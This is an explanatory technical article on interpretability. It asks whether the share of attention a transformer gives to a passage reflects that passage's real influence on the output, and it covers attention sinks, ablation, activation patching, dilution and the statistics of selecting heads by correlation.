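# Attention mass as a proxy for influence on a model's output

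## What attention mass is and what it is compared with

Attention mass is the share of a transformer model's attention that falls on a chosen part of its input, such as one passage in a prompt or one region of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Inside a transformer, every position in the input draws information from other positions in unequal shares. The model already computes these shares, so adding them up takes very little extra computation. Engineers use the totals to rank search results, attach citations to answers and cut unneeded text from prompts.

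These uses depend on the assumption that a passage that receives a lot of attention also did a lot to shape the output. The idea dates back to the paper that introduced the transformer, in which Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, because some of the attention patterns in their model seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. Whether the assumption holds depends a good deal on what "shaping the output" means, and researchers have defined it in several ways when comparing it with attention.

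### How a transformer computes attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts how a language model works inside. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, then a feed-forward step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

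The attention step consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. The original transformer had eight in each layer. For every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The queries and keys serve only to set the weights: the better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more the first position draws on the second. The value vector holds the information that the head would copy. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

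Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the head dimension, the length of each query and key. The softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Suppose that d is 4 and that a query's products with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises the number e to each of these powers (7.39, 2.72 and 1) and divides by their total, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by √d is there because products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards giving one position nearly everything, which makes training harder.

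In most current language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows, by rewriting the attention formula, that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. Attention weights describe only where the head reads from. A head can place a large weight on a position whose value vector contributes almost nothing, and some positions, known as attention sinks, regularly collect weight this way.

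### From attention weights to attention mass

To get the attention mass of a passage, one adds up the weights that fall on its tokens. Weights always run from some position to another, so one also has to choose the positions from which to measure. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE³RANK*, a system that ranks search results by attention, give the usual definition. For one head, a passage S and n reading positions,

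mass(S) = (1/n) Σₜ Σⱼ A(t, j)

where t runs over the reading positions, j runs over the tokens of S, and A(t, j) is the attention weight from t to j. For a set of heads, they average this number over the set. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

An invented five-token input shows how much is left to choice in measuring attention mass. It has a start marker, the two-token passage "Rome won" and the two-token question "Who ?". Heads A and B are in an early layer, and head C is in a late one.

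| Head | Reading from | Start | Rome | won | Who | ? | Mass on "Rome won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – | 0.20 |
| A | ? | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| B | Who | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| B | ? | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | Who | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 |
| C | ? | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

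The attention mass of one passage in a single run of a model depends on which heads, layers and tokens are included. Head A's mass on the passage is 0.70 from the last token, 0.20 from the token before it, and 0.45 averaged over the question. From the last token, the early layer averages 0.375 and the late layer 0.80. The average of all three heads is 0.52 from the last token and 0.41 over the whole question. Averaging only heads A and C over the question gives 0.575.

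Published work differs on each of these choices. Yan and colleagues set out to improve rankers that measure attention from the tokens of the question. Their system first writes reasoning about the question and the candidate passages, then measures attention from the tokens of that reasoning. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure it from the tokens of the answer.

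Yan and colleagues average over two of the 1,152 heads in their mid-sized model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) keeps a separate figure for every head, which also comes to 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. The choice of heads can matter a great deal. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a small model had to name the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head put high weight on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

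*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming* also divides the summed attention by the size of the image region to get attention per token. A sum favours long passages. If a head spread its weight evenly over 100 tokens, an 80-token passage would have a mass of 0.80 and a 4-token passage 0.04, even though every token received the same weight.

### Similarity, log-probability and retrieval

Researchers often compare attention with one of two kinds of model output. The first is the embedding, which is used in search. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so that a computer can compare texts by comparing their vectors. A transformer produces one vector per token, so the model has to reduce these to one. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists the common ways to do this, which include averaging all the token vectors and taking the vector of one dedicated summary token.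 Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a summary token in *Qwen3 Embedding*. They append an end marker to the text and take the marker's vector from the last layer.

The retrieval similarity of a query and a document is usually the dot product of their embeddings or the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Training raises the similarity for pairs of questions and relevant passages and lowers it for other pairs, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes. An embedding model of this type processes the document without the query, so the attention weights inside the document are the same for every query, while the similarity changes with the query.

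The other output comes from text generation. A language model gives each token of an answer a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4. Researchers mostly use the logarithm of the answer's probability, here about −0.92, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. A log-probability closer to zero means the answer is more likely.

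Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines the two. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. For every question, their system picked the chunks whose embeddings had the highest dot products with the question's embedding. It attached each chunk to the question separately, had a language model generate the answer from the combined text, and weighted each chunk's answer probabilities by its retrieval score. A simpler arrangement puts several chunks into one prompt, where they share the attention of the same heads.

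### Four outcomes that can disagree

As a realistic example, suppose that someone asks a RAG system when the town library reopened. The search returns two copies, from different websites, of a notice that the library opened in 1921, closed for repairs in 2015 and reopened in 2018. The model answers "1921". In the heads under study, the first copy has an attention mass of 0.5, more than anything else in the prompt.

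**Relevance** is a relation between the passage and the question, and people usually judge it without looking at any model's answer. An assessor would give the first copy the highest rating because it is about the right library and contains the right date.

**The model's score or probability** is any number the model itself produces. The notice would have a high retrieval similarity, and the model might give "1921" a probability of 0.80. It matters which answer the probability is for. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a way of grading passages by the probability of the true answer, which here is "2018" and could have a probability as low as 0.15.

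**Correctness** is whether the answer matches the truth, and "1921" is wrong. Even a correct answer would not have proved that the passage helped. On the Natural Questions dataset, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered 11.8% of questions correctly in cases where none of the retrieved documents contained the answer.

**The removal effect** is the change in output when the passage is deleted. If only the first copy is deleted, the second still supplies the date, so the probability of "1921" falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. Deleting both copies might lower it to 0.02.

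In this case, attention mass and relevance are high and the model is confident, but its answer is wrong and removal has almost no effect. A researcher would therefore call attention a good proxy if they tested it against relevance, but a poor one if they tested it against removal.

Measurements on real systems show similar gaps. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2025) compared the relevance of retrieved passages with the gain in answer quality over a prompt without any. It reported Pearson correlations, which measure how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation, used in other studies, applies the same measure to ranks, so it reflects only how similarly two quantities order the same items.

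Tian and colleagues found small positive correlations, which shrank as the prompt held more documents. Some highly relevant sets of passages brought little gain, while the researchers found no sign of large gains from passages of low relevance. They measured answer quality by similarity to documents that assessors had marked as relevant, which is a looser test than checking the answer itself.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did check answers, counting a passage as useful to a model if the model answered wrongly without it and correctly with it. On two of their datasets, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence met this test for a given model. Sometimes the model could already answer correctly without the passage. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, got 76% of TriviaQA questions right with no passage. In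 other cases the model could not use a passage that people found clear.

They also ranked passages by attention weight and compared the ranking with these usefulness labels, using a standard score that rewards placing useful passages near the top. For Llama 3.1-8B, ranking by attention scored 38.2, the search engine's original order scored 52.3, and ranking by the probability of a provisional answer given each passage scored 61.3. The labels come from testing one passage at a time, so they leave out the effects of combining passages. Even so, attention clearly failed as a stand-in for usefulness to the answer, though this result is not a finding about relevance.

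### Influence, ablation and activation patching

From here on, "influence" means the removal effect, which is how much the output changes when part of the input or model is removed or replaced. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the word this way and measure influence as the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer. They grade methods for estimating influence by how well predicted effects match actual ones. Removing one copy of the library notice lowers the log-probability by about 0.01, and removing both lowers it by about 3.7, so the influence of two passages together can far exceed the sum of their separate influences. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) instead uses "influence" for the response at a later point in the network to a small change in a head's output, and its term "importance" is closer to the removal effect.

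Ablation measures influence directly by removing part of the input or the model, running the model again and comparing the outputs. A researcher can delete a passage of text, or leave it in place and block all attention to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention to steps in a model's written reasoning, and notes that a large effect need not make the answer less accurate. An attention head's output can be replaced with zeros or with its average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They also warn that backup heads can take over part of a removed head's work, which makes the removed head look less important than it is. Ablation also needs an extra run of the model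 for every removal, and avoiding these runs is a large part of the appeal of attention mass.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from a different input, so the researcher can choose which information to change. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. The first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the internal states. The second processes "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts one saved state from the Eiffel Tower run at the same layer and position. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish this from testing whether a state is necessary, which involves inserting a state from an altered prompt into a run that otherwise works and checking whether the answer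 breaks. If the answer requires two components to be intact, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that varying how the prompt is altered and how the change is measured could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

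## Why a large attention weight can have a small effect

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, but attention mass measures only the weight. A heavily attended passage can have little influence on the answer for several reasons, and researchers have measured how common some of them are.

### From weights to contributions

Once a head has added up its weighted value vectors, an output matrix converts the sum into a vector of the size that the rest of the model uses. Multiplying the sum by this matrix gives the same result as multiplying each value vector first and adding afterwards. The head's output at position t is therefore a sum with one term per token:

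output(t) = Σⱼ A(t, j) f(j)

Here A(t, j) is the attention weight from t to j, and f(j) is token j's value vector multiplied by the output matrix.

A language model computes the logit of a possible next token as the dot product of its final state with a fixed vector for that token. The projection of token j is the dot product of f(j) with the answer's vector. It measures how much the head would raise the answer's logit if it gave token j all its attention. The token's direct contribution to the logit is its attention weight times its projection. A normalisation step before the logits rescales all contributions by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Some researchers use the projection to find heads that matter for an answer.

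In this example, the question is when the town library reopened, and the correct answer is "2018". The table gives invented figures for one head that reads from the last token of the prompt.

| Token | Attention weight | Projection on "2018" | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "2018" | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| "1921" | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

In total, the head raises the logit of "2018" by 0.47. The start marker has 70% of the attention but makes the smallest contribution. The token "1921" has the least attention, yet it lowers the logit, and its contribution is almost three times the size of the marker's. Attention weights are never negative, so attention mass cannot show whether a token supports the answer or works against it.

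### Short value vectors and attention sinks

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed a norm-based analysis, which replaces the attention weight with the length (norm) of the weighted vector A(t, j) f(j). The paper applied it to BERT, an early transformer in which every position can attend to every other. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give a lot of weight to punctuation and to a separator token that marks the end of a stretch of text. The paper found that the transformed vectors f(j) of these tokens are short, so the tokens add little to the output.

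For separator tokens, the Spearman correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two factors largely cancelled. For ordinary words it was −0.06. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than smaller weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's rarity had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

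Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether vector lengths are more useful than weights, using a German-to-English translation model. They matched words across the two languages by picking the source word with the highest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared the matches with human ones. Using lengths instead of weights lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 in the best layer. Averaged over all layers, the rate fell from 68.5 to 60.4, so most layers gave poor matches either way.

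Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Llama-2-7B, they found that heads in all but the lowest two layers attend heavily to the first token, regardless of its meaning. They attribute this to the weights having to sum to 1, which means a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it. The first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them.

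*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. Early feed-forward blocks give a few tokens extreme values, and normalisation turns these into nearly constant vectors that heads can easily single out. Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks without making the models worse at predicting text, which suggests that sinks result from design and training choices and that language modelling doesn't require them.

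Recent measurements confirm that sinks have short value vectors in current models too. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, examined five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token received 71% of the attention in Llama 3.1-8B but accounted for 14% of the attention layers' output. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

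A small contribution does not guarantee a small removal effect. If someone deletes the start marker from the library example, the other two weights have to sum to 1 again. They rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the head now raises the logit of "2018" by 1.33 instead of 0.47. Setting the marker's value vector to zero while keeping the weights would have lowered the figure by only 0.07. For a passage S with mass m, deletion lowers the head's contribution by

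m × (p(S) − p(R))

where p(S) is the average projection of the passage's tokens, weighted by attention, and p(R) is the same average for the rest of the prompt. This assumes that the deletion leaves the states of the other tokens unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues found that this redistribution can badly damage a model's predictions. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping the keys and values of only the latest 1,024. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content made little difference. The damage was smaller for Falcon-7B, where dropping the first tokens raised perplexity only from about 12 to 18. A researcher who judged influence by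 deletion alone would rate the first tokens of Llama-2-13B as vital, although they carry almost no information about the book.

### Contributions that cancel

Long value vectors can have little combined effect if they point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore add direction to the norm-based analysis. Their contribution weight is the product of a token's attention weight, the length of its transformed value vector divided by the length of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle between those vectors. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a token's contribution weight is negative if its vector is more than 90 degrees from the output.

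Direction mattered more than length. For tokens other than the first in Llama 3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%. A contribution weight is by definition the product of attention weight, relative length and cosine, so these figures show which factors vary most but do not validate the measure.

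To validate contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, contribution weights identified the important tokens best and raw attention worst. The main comparison excluded sinks, because ranking by attention would have removed them first and immediately broken the model. Contribution weights are a limited guide to which tokens affect the answer, because they compare a token with the output of one attention layer, and that output need not point towards the answer.

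Sinks can affect the prediction through this cancellation, by subtracting from what other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with a typical cosine between −0.1 and −0.2, as did Mudarisov and colleagues. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that this offsets the many small weights that a head gives to unimportant words, which would otherwise add up along a shared direction. When they scaled the first token's value vector down towards zero in Llama 3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily.

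Some heads lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, which makes the model less likely to repeat them. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied one such head. It collected cases from real text in which the head gave a token a large weight, and in 78% of them, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. If the passage with the answer has a high mass in such a head, the head is making the answer less likely.

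A contribution can also be harmful because of how the rest of the model uses it. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, trained a gate that scales each weighted value vector before a model adds them up. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require evidence from several passages, the gate let through 89% of the contribution from supporting passages and about half of the contribution from distracting ones. Despite this clear separation, the final ranking of evidence improved only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

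### Positions that mix many tokens

In the first layer, attending to the position of "2018" means reading the word "2018". In later layers, the state at that position also includes information that earlier layers copied from other positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated this mixing in BERT by measuring how strongly each state responds to small changes in each input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 31% of the total response after the first layer, 14% after the sixth and 11% after the twelfth and last.

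In BERT's last layer, a simple linear transformation could still recover the input token from its state in 93% of cases. In the last two layers, however, about 30% of states responded more strongly to some other token than to their own. BERT's positions can draw on text to both sides, so the exact figures may not hold for models whose positions can draw only on earlier text.

Because of mixing, attention mass can understate or overstate a passage's influence. If an early layer copies the year from the library notice into the state of the question mark, a late head can retrieve it by attending to the question mark. The notice then has a low mass in that head although it supplied the answer. A late head might also attend to the second copy of the notice and pick up information that came from the first. In a model where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, a passage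 can't absorb information from later text, so the order of passages affects how much their states can mix.

### Routes that bypass the head

An attention head's output is one term in a long sum. Sun and colleagues write the state at each position, called the residual stream, as the initial token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Llama 3-8B has 32 attention blocks, each with many heads, and 32 feed-forward blocks. Information can reach the final state through other heads, or stay in the residual stream and skip a layer.

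Feed-forward blocks have no attention weights, so attention mass leaves out everything they add. They can also transform what a head has copied. For example, a head might copy "Eiffel Tower" to the last position, where a later feed-forward block produces "Paris". The head's own output would have almost no projection on "Paris", even though the answer depends on that output. The direct contribution in the library example would miss this effect because it covers only the direct path from a head to the logits.

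The model may not need a passage to answer, as with the many TriviaQA questions that Llama 3.1-8B could answer from memory. A head's effect also depends on how large its output is relative to the rest of the residual stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the residual stream can grow with depth, so an early layer's output makes up a shrinking fraction of what late layers read. The same attention mass in two layers can therefore account for very different shares of the model's state.

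### Different weights, same output

If three tokens have the one-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3, a head with attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 outputs 2.0, and so does a head with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token's weight is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but later parts of the model receive the same output from the head.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can generally produce the same output from an attention head when a text has more tokens than the value vector has numbers. With n tokens and value vectors of d numbers, keeping the output fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes d + 1 conditions on n weights, which leaves at least n − d − 1 degrees of freedom. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. In long texts, the output therefore doesn't uniquely determine the attention weights,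 which statisticians would call unidentifiable.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the output. For texts of up to 64 tokens, it equals ordinary attention. For longer texts, the two became less correlated as length increased, and BERT's large weights on the separator token mostly disappeared under effective attention, in agreement with the norm-based analysis. Effective attention can be negative, however, so its sum over a passage can't be read as a share. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different adjustment that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

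Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argued in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof doesn't account for where weights come from. A head computes its weights from products of queries and keys, which have a limited number of dimensions, and this restricts the weights it can produce. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each, none of which could have come from the head's queries and keys. They concluded that weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, though still not always unique.

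For attention mass, the objection weakens the result but doesn't remove the problem. A model computes one definite set of weights on any given prompt, and changing them at random would usually change the output. But Brunner and colleagues showed that a large difference in mass doesn't always produce a difference in output.

### How competing text dilutes attention mass

Because attention weights sum to 1, the mass of a passage depends on everything else in the prompt. Let s(j) be the score of token j before the softmax, S the passage and R the rest of the text. The log-sum-exp of a group of tokens is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated scores:

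LSE(S) = log Σⱼ exp(s(j)), with j running over the tokens of S

By the definition of the softmax, the passage's mass for one head and one reading position is

mass(S) = exp(LSE(S)) / [exp(LSE(S)) + exp(LSE(R))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(LSE(S)) gives

mass(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[LSE(S) − LSE(R)])) = σ(LSE(S) − LSE(R))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Mass is thus a measure of the difference between two totals, and it can change while the passage's own total stays fixed.

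Suppose a 20-token passage has a mass of 0.8 in a prompt with 100 other tokens. The ratio of passage to competing text is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and the difference between the log-sum-exps is log 4, about 1.39. If the competing text grows to 2,000 tokens with similar scores, its total grows twentyfold and LSE(R) rises by log 20, about 3.00. The difference falls to −1.61 and the mass to 0.17. The scores inside the passage are unchanged, and each of its tokens still receives 20 times the weight of a typical competing token. To restore a mass of 0.8, every score in the passage would have to rise by 3.00.

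*LaPA²* (2025) found that as a model wrote more, the attention on a fixed opening text fell roughly in inverse proportion to total length, an effect it calls attention dilution. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for a single target token in a text of L tokens. The weight on the target is 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r), where r is the average ratio of another token's exponentiated score to the target's. Curves of this form fitted the measured weights with R² between 0.91 and 0.94.

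How fast a passage loses attention mass as text is added depends on the scores of the added text. Irrelevant text with very low scores barely dilutes the passage, while a close paraphrase of it might take half its attention. But *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves that when all scores lie between −B and B, the share of any fixed-size window shrinks towards zero as the text grows. For ordinary softmax attention, no token in a text of t tokens can have a weight above exp(2B)/t. With B = 5, this limit only constrains the weights beyond about 22,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it is 0.022.

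Dilution by added tokens can reduce a passage's effect by less than it reduces the passage's attention weight. If the added tokens have value vectors close to zero, they shrink the head's output without changing its direction. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a normalisation step can then scale the output back up. Normalisation restores less of the effect when the model first adds the output to a large residual stream, because it then rescales the whole sum rather than the head's output alone.

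In some models, the weights also don't have to sum to 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a variant with a learned constant in the softmax denominator. When no token scores well, the constant makes up most of the denominator and the head outputs very little. All passages can then have a low mass at once, so a mass of 0.3 does not imply that 0.7 went to other text. Comparing masses is safest within one prompt, one head and one reading position.

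### When mass should track effect

In the deletion formula, m × (p(S) − p(R)), a passage's effect through a single head is proportional to its mass if the difference in projections is the same for every passage being compared. That requires the passages to have similar value vectors, at least in the direction of the answer. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, with sinks excluded, the value vectors in a head have nearly the same length, which brings most heads closer to this condition. Their directions still differ, which is why attention alone explained less than half of the variance in contributions.

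The passage also has to differ from the rest of the prompt for its deletion to have a large effect. Suppose that the two copies of the library notice have masses of 0.5 and 0.4 and a projection of 3 each, and that everything else has a projection of zero. The head raises the answer's logit by 2.7. If someone deletes the first copy, which had half of the attention, the second copy's mass rises to 0.8 and the head still raises the logit by 2.4, only a ninth less than before.

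Attention mass in a head can predict the effect on the whole model's output only if that head, or a small group of similar heads, is the main route from the passage to the answer. This is more likely when the answer appears word for word in one passage and the model cannot answer from memory. If the model can answer from memory, or if other heads carry the same information, the head may draw heavily on the passage, as its weights suggest, and still have no effect on the output.

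Finally, the head has to write towards the answer, so that p(S) is larger than p(R). If a head suppresses what it attends to, putting more mass on a passage lowers the answer's logit further. If a head's output doesn't affect the answer, the passage's mass could go from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing the logit. Averaging mass over all heads mixes these cases with heads that do write towards the answer, so the average can stay the same while attention moves from a head that raises the answer's logit to one that lowers it.

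## How one head's attention is correlated with retrieval similarity and log-probability

A researcher can look for heads that affect the output by varying the input, recording each head's attention mass on a chosen passage together with the model's output, and computing one correlation per head. This takes little compute because a single run on each version of the input gives the measurements for every head, but the correlations are easy to misread.

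### The procedure

1. Choose a span of text, such as the sentence in the library notice that gives the reopening date.
2. Write many versions of the input that contains it.
3. Run the model on each version and record every head's attention mass from the summary token to the span.
4. Record the output. For an embedding model, this is the retrieval similarity to a fixed query. For a language model, it is the log-probability of the first token of a chosen answer.
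5. For each head, compute the correlation between mass and output across the versions.
6. Keep the heads whose correlation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9.
7. Test those heads on new inputs.

The attention mass in step 3 is the sum of attention weights from one position. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) uses the same sum, from the last token of a prompt to text that annotators marked as useful, but keeps the heads where the sum is highest. The correlation procedure instead keeps the heads where the sum rises and falls with the output, which can be different heads.

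The invented figures below are for an embedding model and a two-sentence document. The second sentence, "It reopened in 2018", is the span and stays the same throughout. The first sentence varies from mostly about the swimming pool next door to mostly about the library.

| Version | Mass, head A | Mass, head B | Similarity to "When did the library reopen?" | Similarity to "When does the pool open?" |
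|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

With x for the mass and y for the similarity, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For head A and the library query this is 0.033 / √(0.07 × 0.0184), or 0.92. Head B's correlation is −0.07, although it gives the span about 80% of its attention in every version. Its mass hardly varies, so there is little for the similarity to vary with. Head B could be the model's main route to the span and still fail the test.

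The Spearman correlation is 0.89 because versions 1 and 2 swap places between the rankings by mass and by similarity, as do versions 4 and 5. Head A therefore fails a threshold of 0.9 on this measure, though it passes on the other.

The last column shows how much the correlation depends on the query. Head A's attention masses are the same for both queries, but their correlation with similarity to the pool query is −0.94. A high correlation is therefore a property of a particular head, document and query together, and a researcher who tried only the library query would not see this.

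In a language model, the question is part of the prompt, so the attention masses can depend on it. The outcome, the log-probability of the answer's first token, is hard to interpret. If the model splits numbers into groups of three digits, the first token of "2018" is "201", which also begins "2015", the year the library closed for repairs. An edit that makes the model more likely to begin with "The library reopened in" lowers the log-probability of "201" as the first token, even though the model may be just as sure of the date. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that the strength and even the direction of the link between log-probability and correctness depend on the dataset.

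### Published figures

*Eyes-on-Me* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a security study of retrieval systems, found that attention in a small subset of heads had correlations above 0.9 with retrieval similarity and with log-probability.

The correlations vary widely between heads. In layers 14 to 16 of Gemma-2b-it, a small language model, the Spearman correlation between a head's attention and log-probability ranges from −0.52 to 0.95, with both extremes in layer 14. Of the 24 heads in those layers, two have correlations above 0.85 and seven have negative correlations. The median is about 0.3.

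Chen and colleagues count 15 heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B with correlations above 0.9, 35 above 0.85 and 55 above 0.8. Another 24 have correlations below −0.85. The model has 336 heads, 14 in each of its 24 layers, according to *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026).

Three details limit what we can conclude from these numbers. Chen and colleagues selected the heads on a single document-query pair, so the selection provides no evidence about other documents or queries. The correlation is described as Pearson in the main text but Spearman in the appendix, which matters for any head close to the threshold. The attention values plotted for Gemma run from about 1.3 to 18, but the mass from a single summary token to a span can't exceed 1, so the plots must show some other quantity, perhaps a sum over many reading positions.

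Small differences of this kind can change which heads a researcher selects. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports that an attempt to rebuild its stored selection of ten heads from the written description of the method recovered three of them. Correcting one setting, the reference layer, raised the number to seven.

### Near-copies

A correlation over 200 versions may rest on much less information than 200 independent observations would provide. Suppose a researcher writes four opening sentences for the library document and makes 50 versions of each by swapping synonyms and moving commas. Within each group, mass and similarity barely change. A plot of the 200 points would show four tight clusters, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on the positions of those clusters.

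The same thing happens when each version is the previous one with a single word changed. Attention mass and retrieval similarity both drift as the edits accumulate, and two quantities that drift over the same series of edits often look related even if they aren't.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this inflating the units of analysis. Their example is a study that measures ten people twice. With ten independent points, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the researchers treat the 20 measurements as independent, the threshold drops to 0.44, even though they still studied only ten people.

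### Chance among hundreds of heads

If a head's attention has no relation to the output, its correlation in a small sample will still rarely be zero. R. A. Fisher worked out the exact distribution in 1915, and Allan (1930), in *A percentile table*, tabulated how true and observed correlations relate in samples of four. For unrelated, normally distributed quantities and N independent points, MathWorld's *Correlation Coefficient--Bivariate Normal Distribution* gives the probability density

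P(r) = c (1 − r²)^((N − 4)/2)

where c is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When N is 4 the exponent is zero, so the density is the same everywhere between −1 and 1. The stretch from 0.9 to 1 covers one twentieth of that range. An unrelated head therefore exceeds 0.9 one time in twenty, and among 336 unrelated heads about 17 would do so.

The number falls quickly as independent points are added:

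| Independent points | Chance that an unrelated head exceeds 0.9 | Expected number among 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 16.8 |
| 6 | 0.7% | 2.4 |
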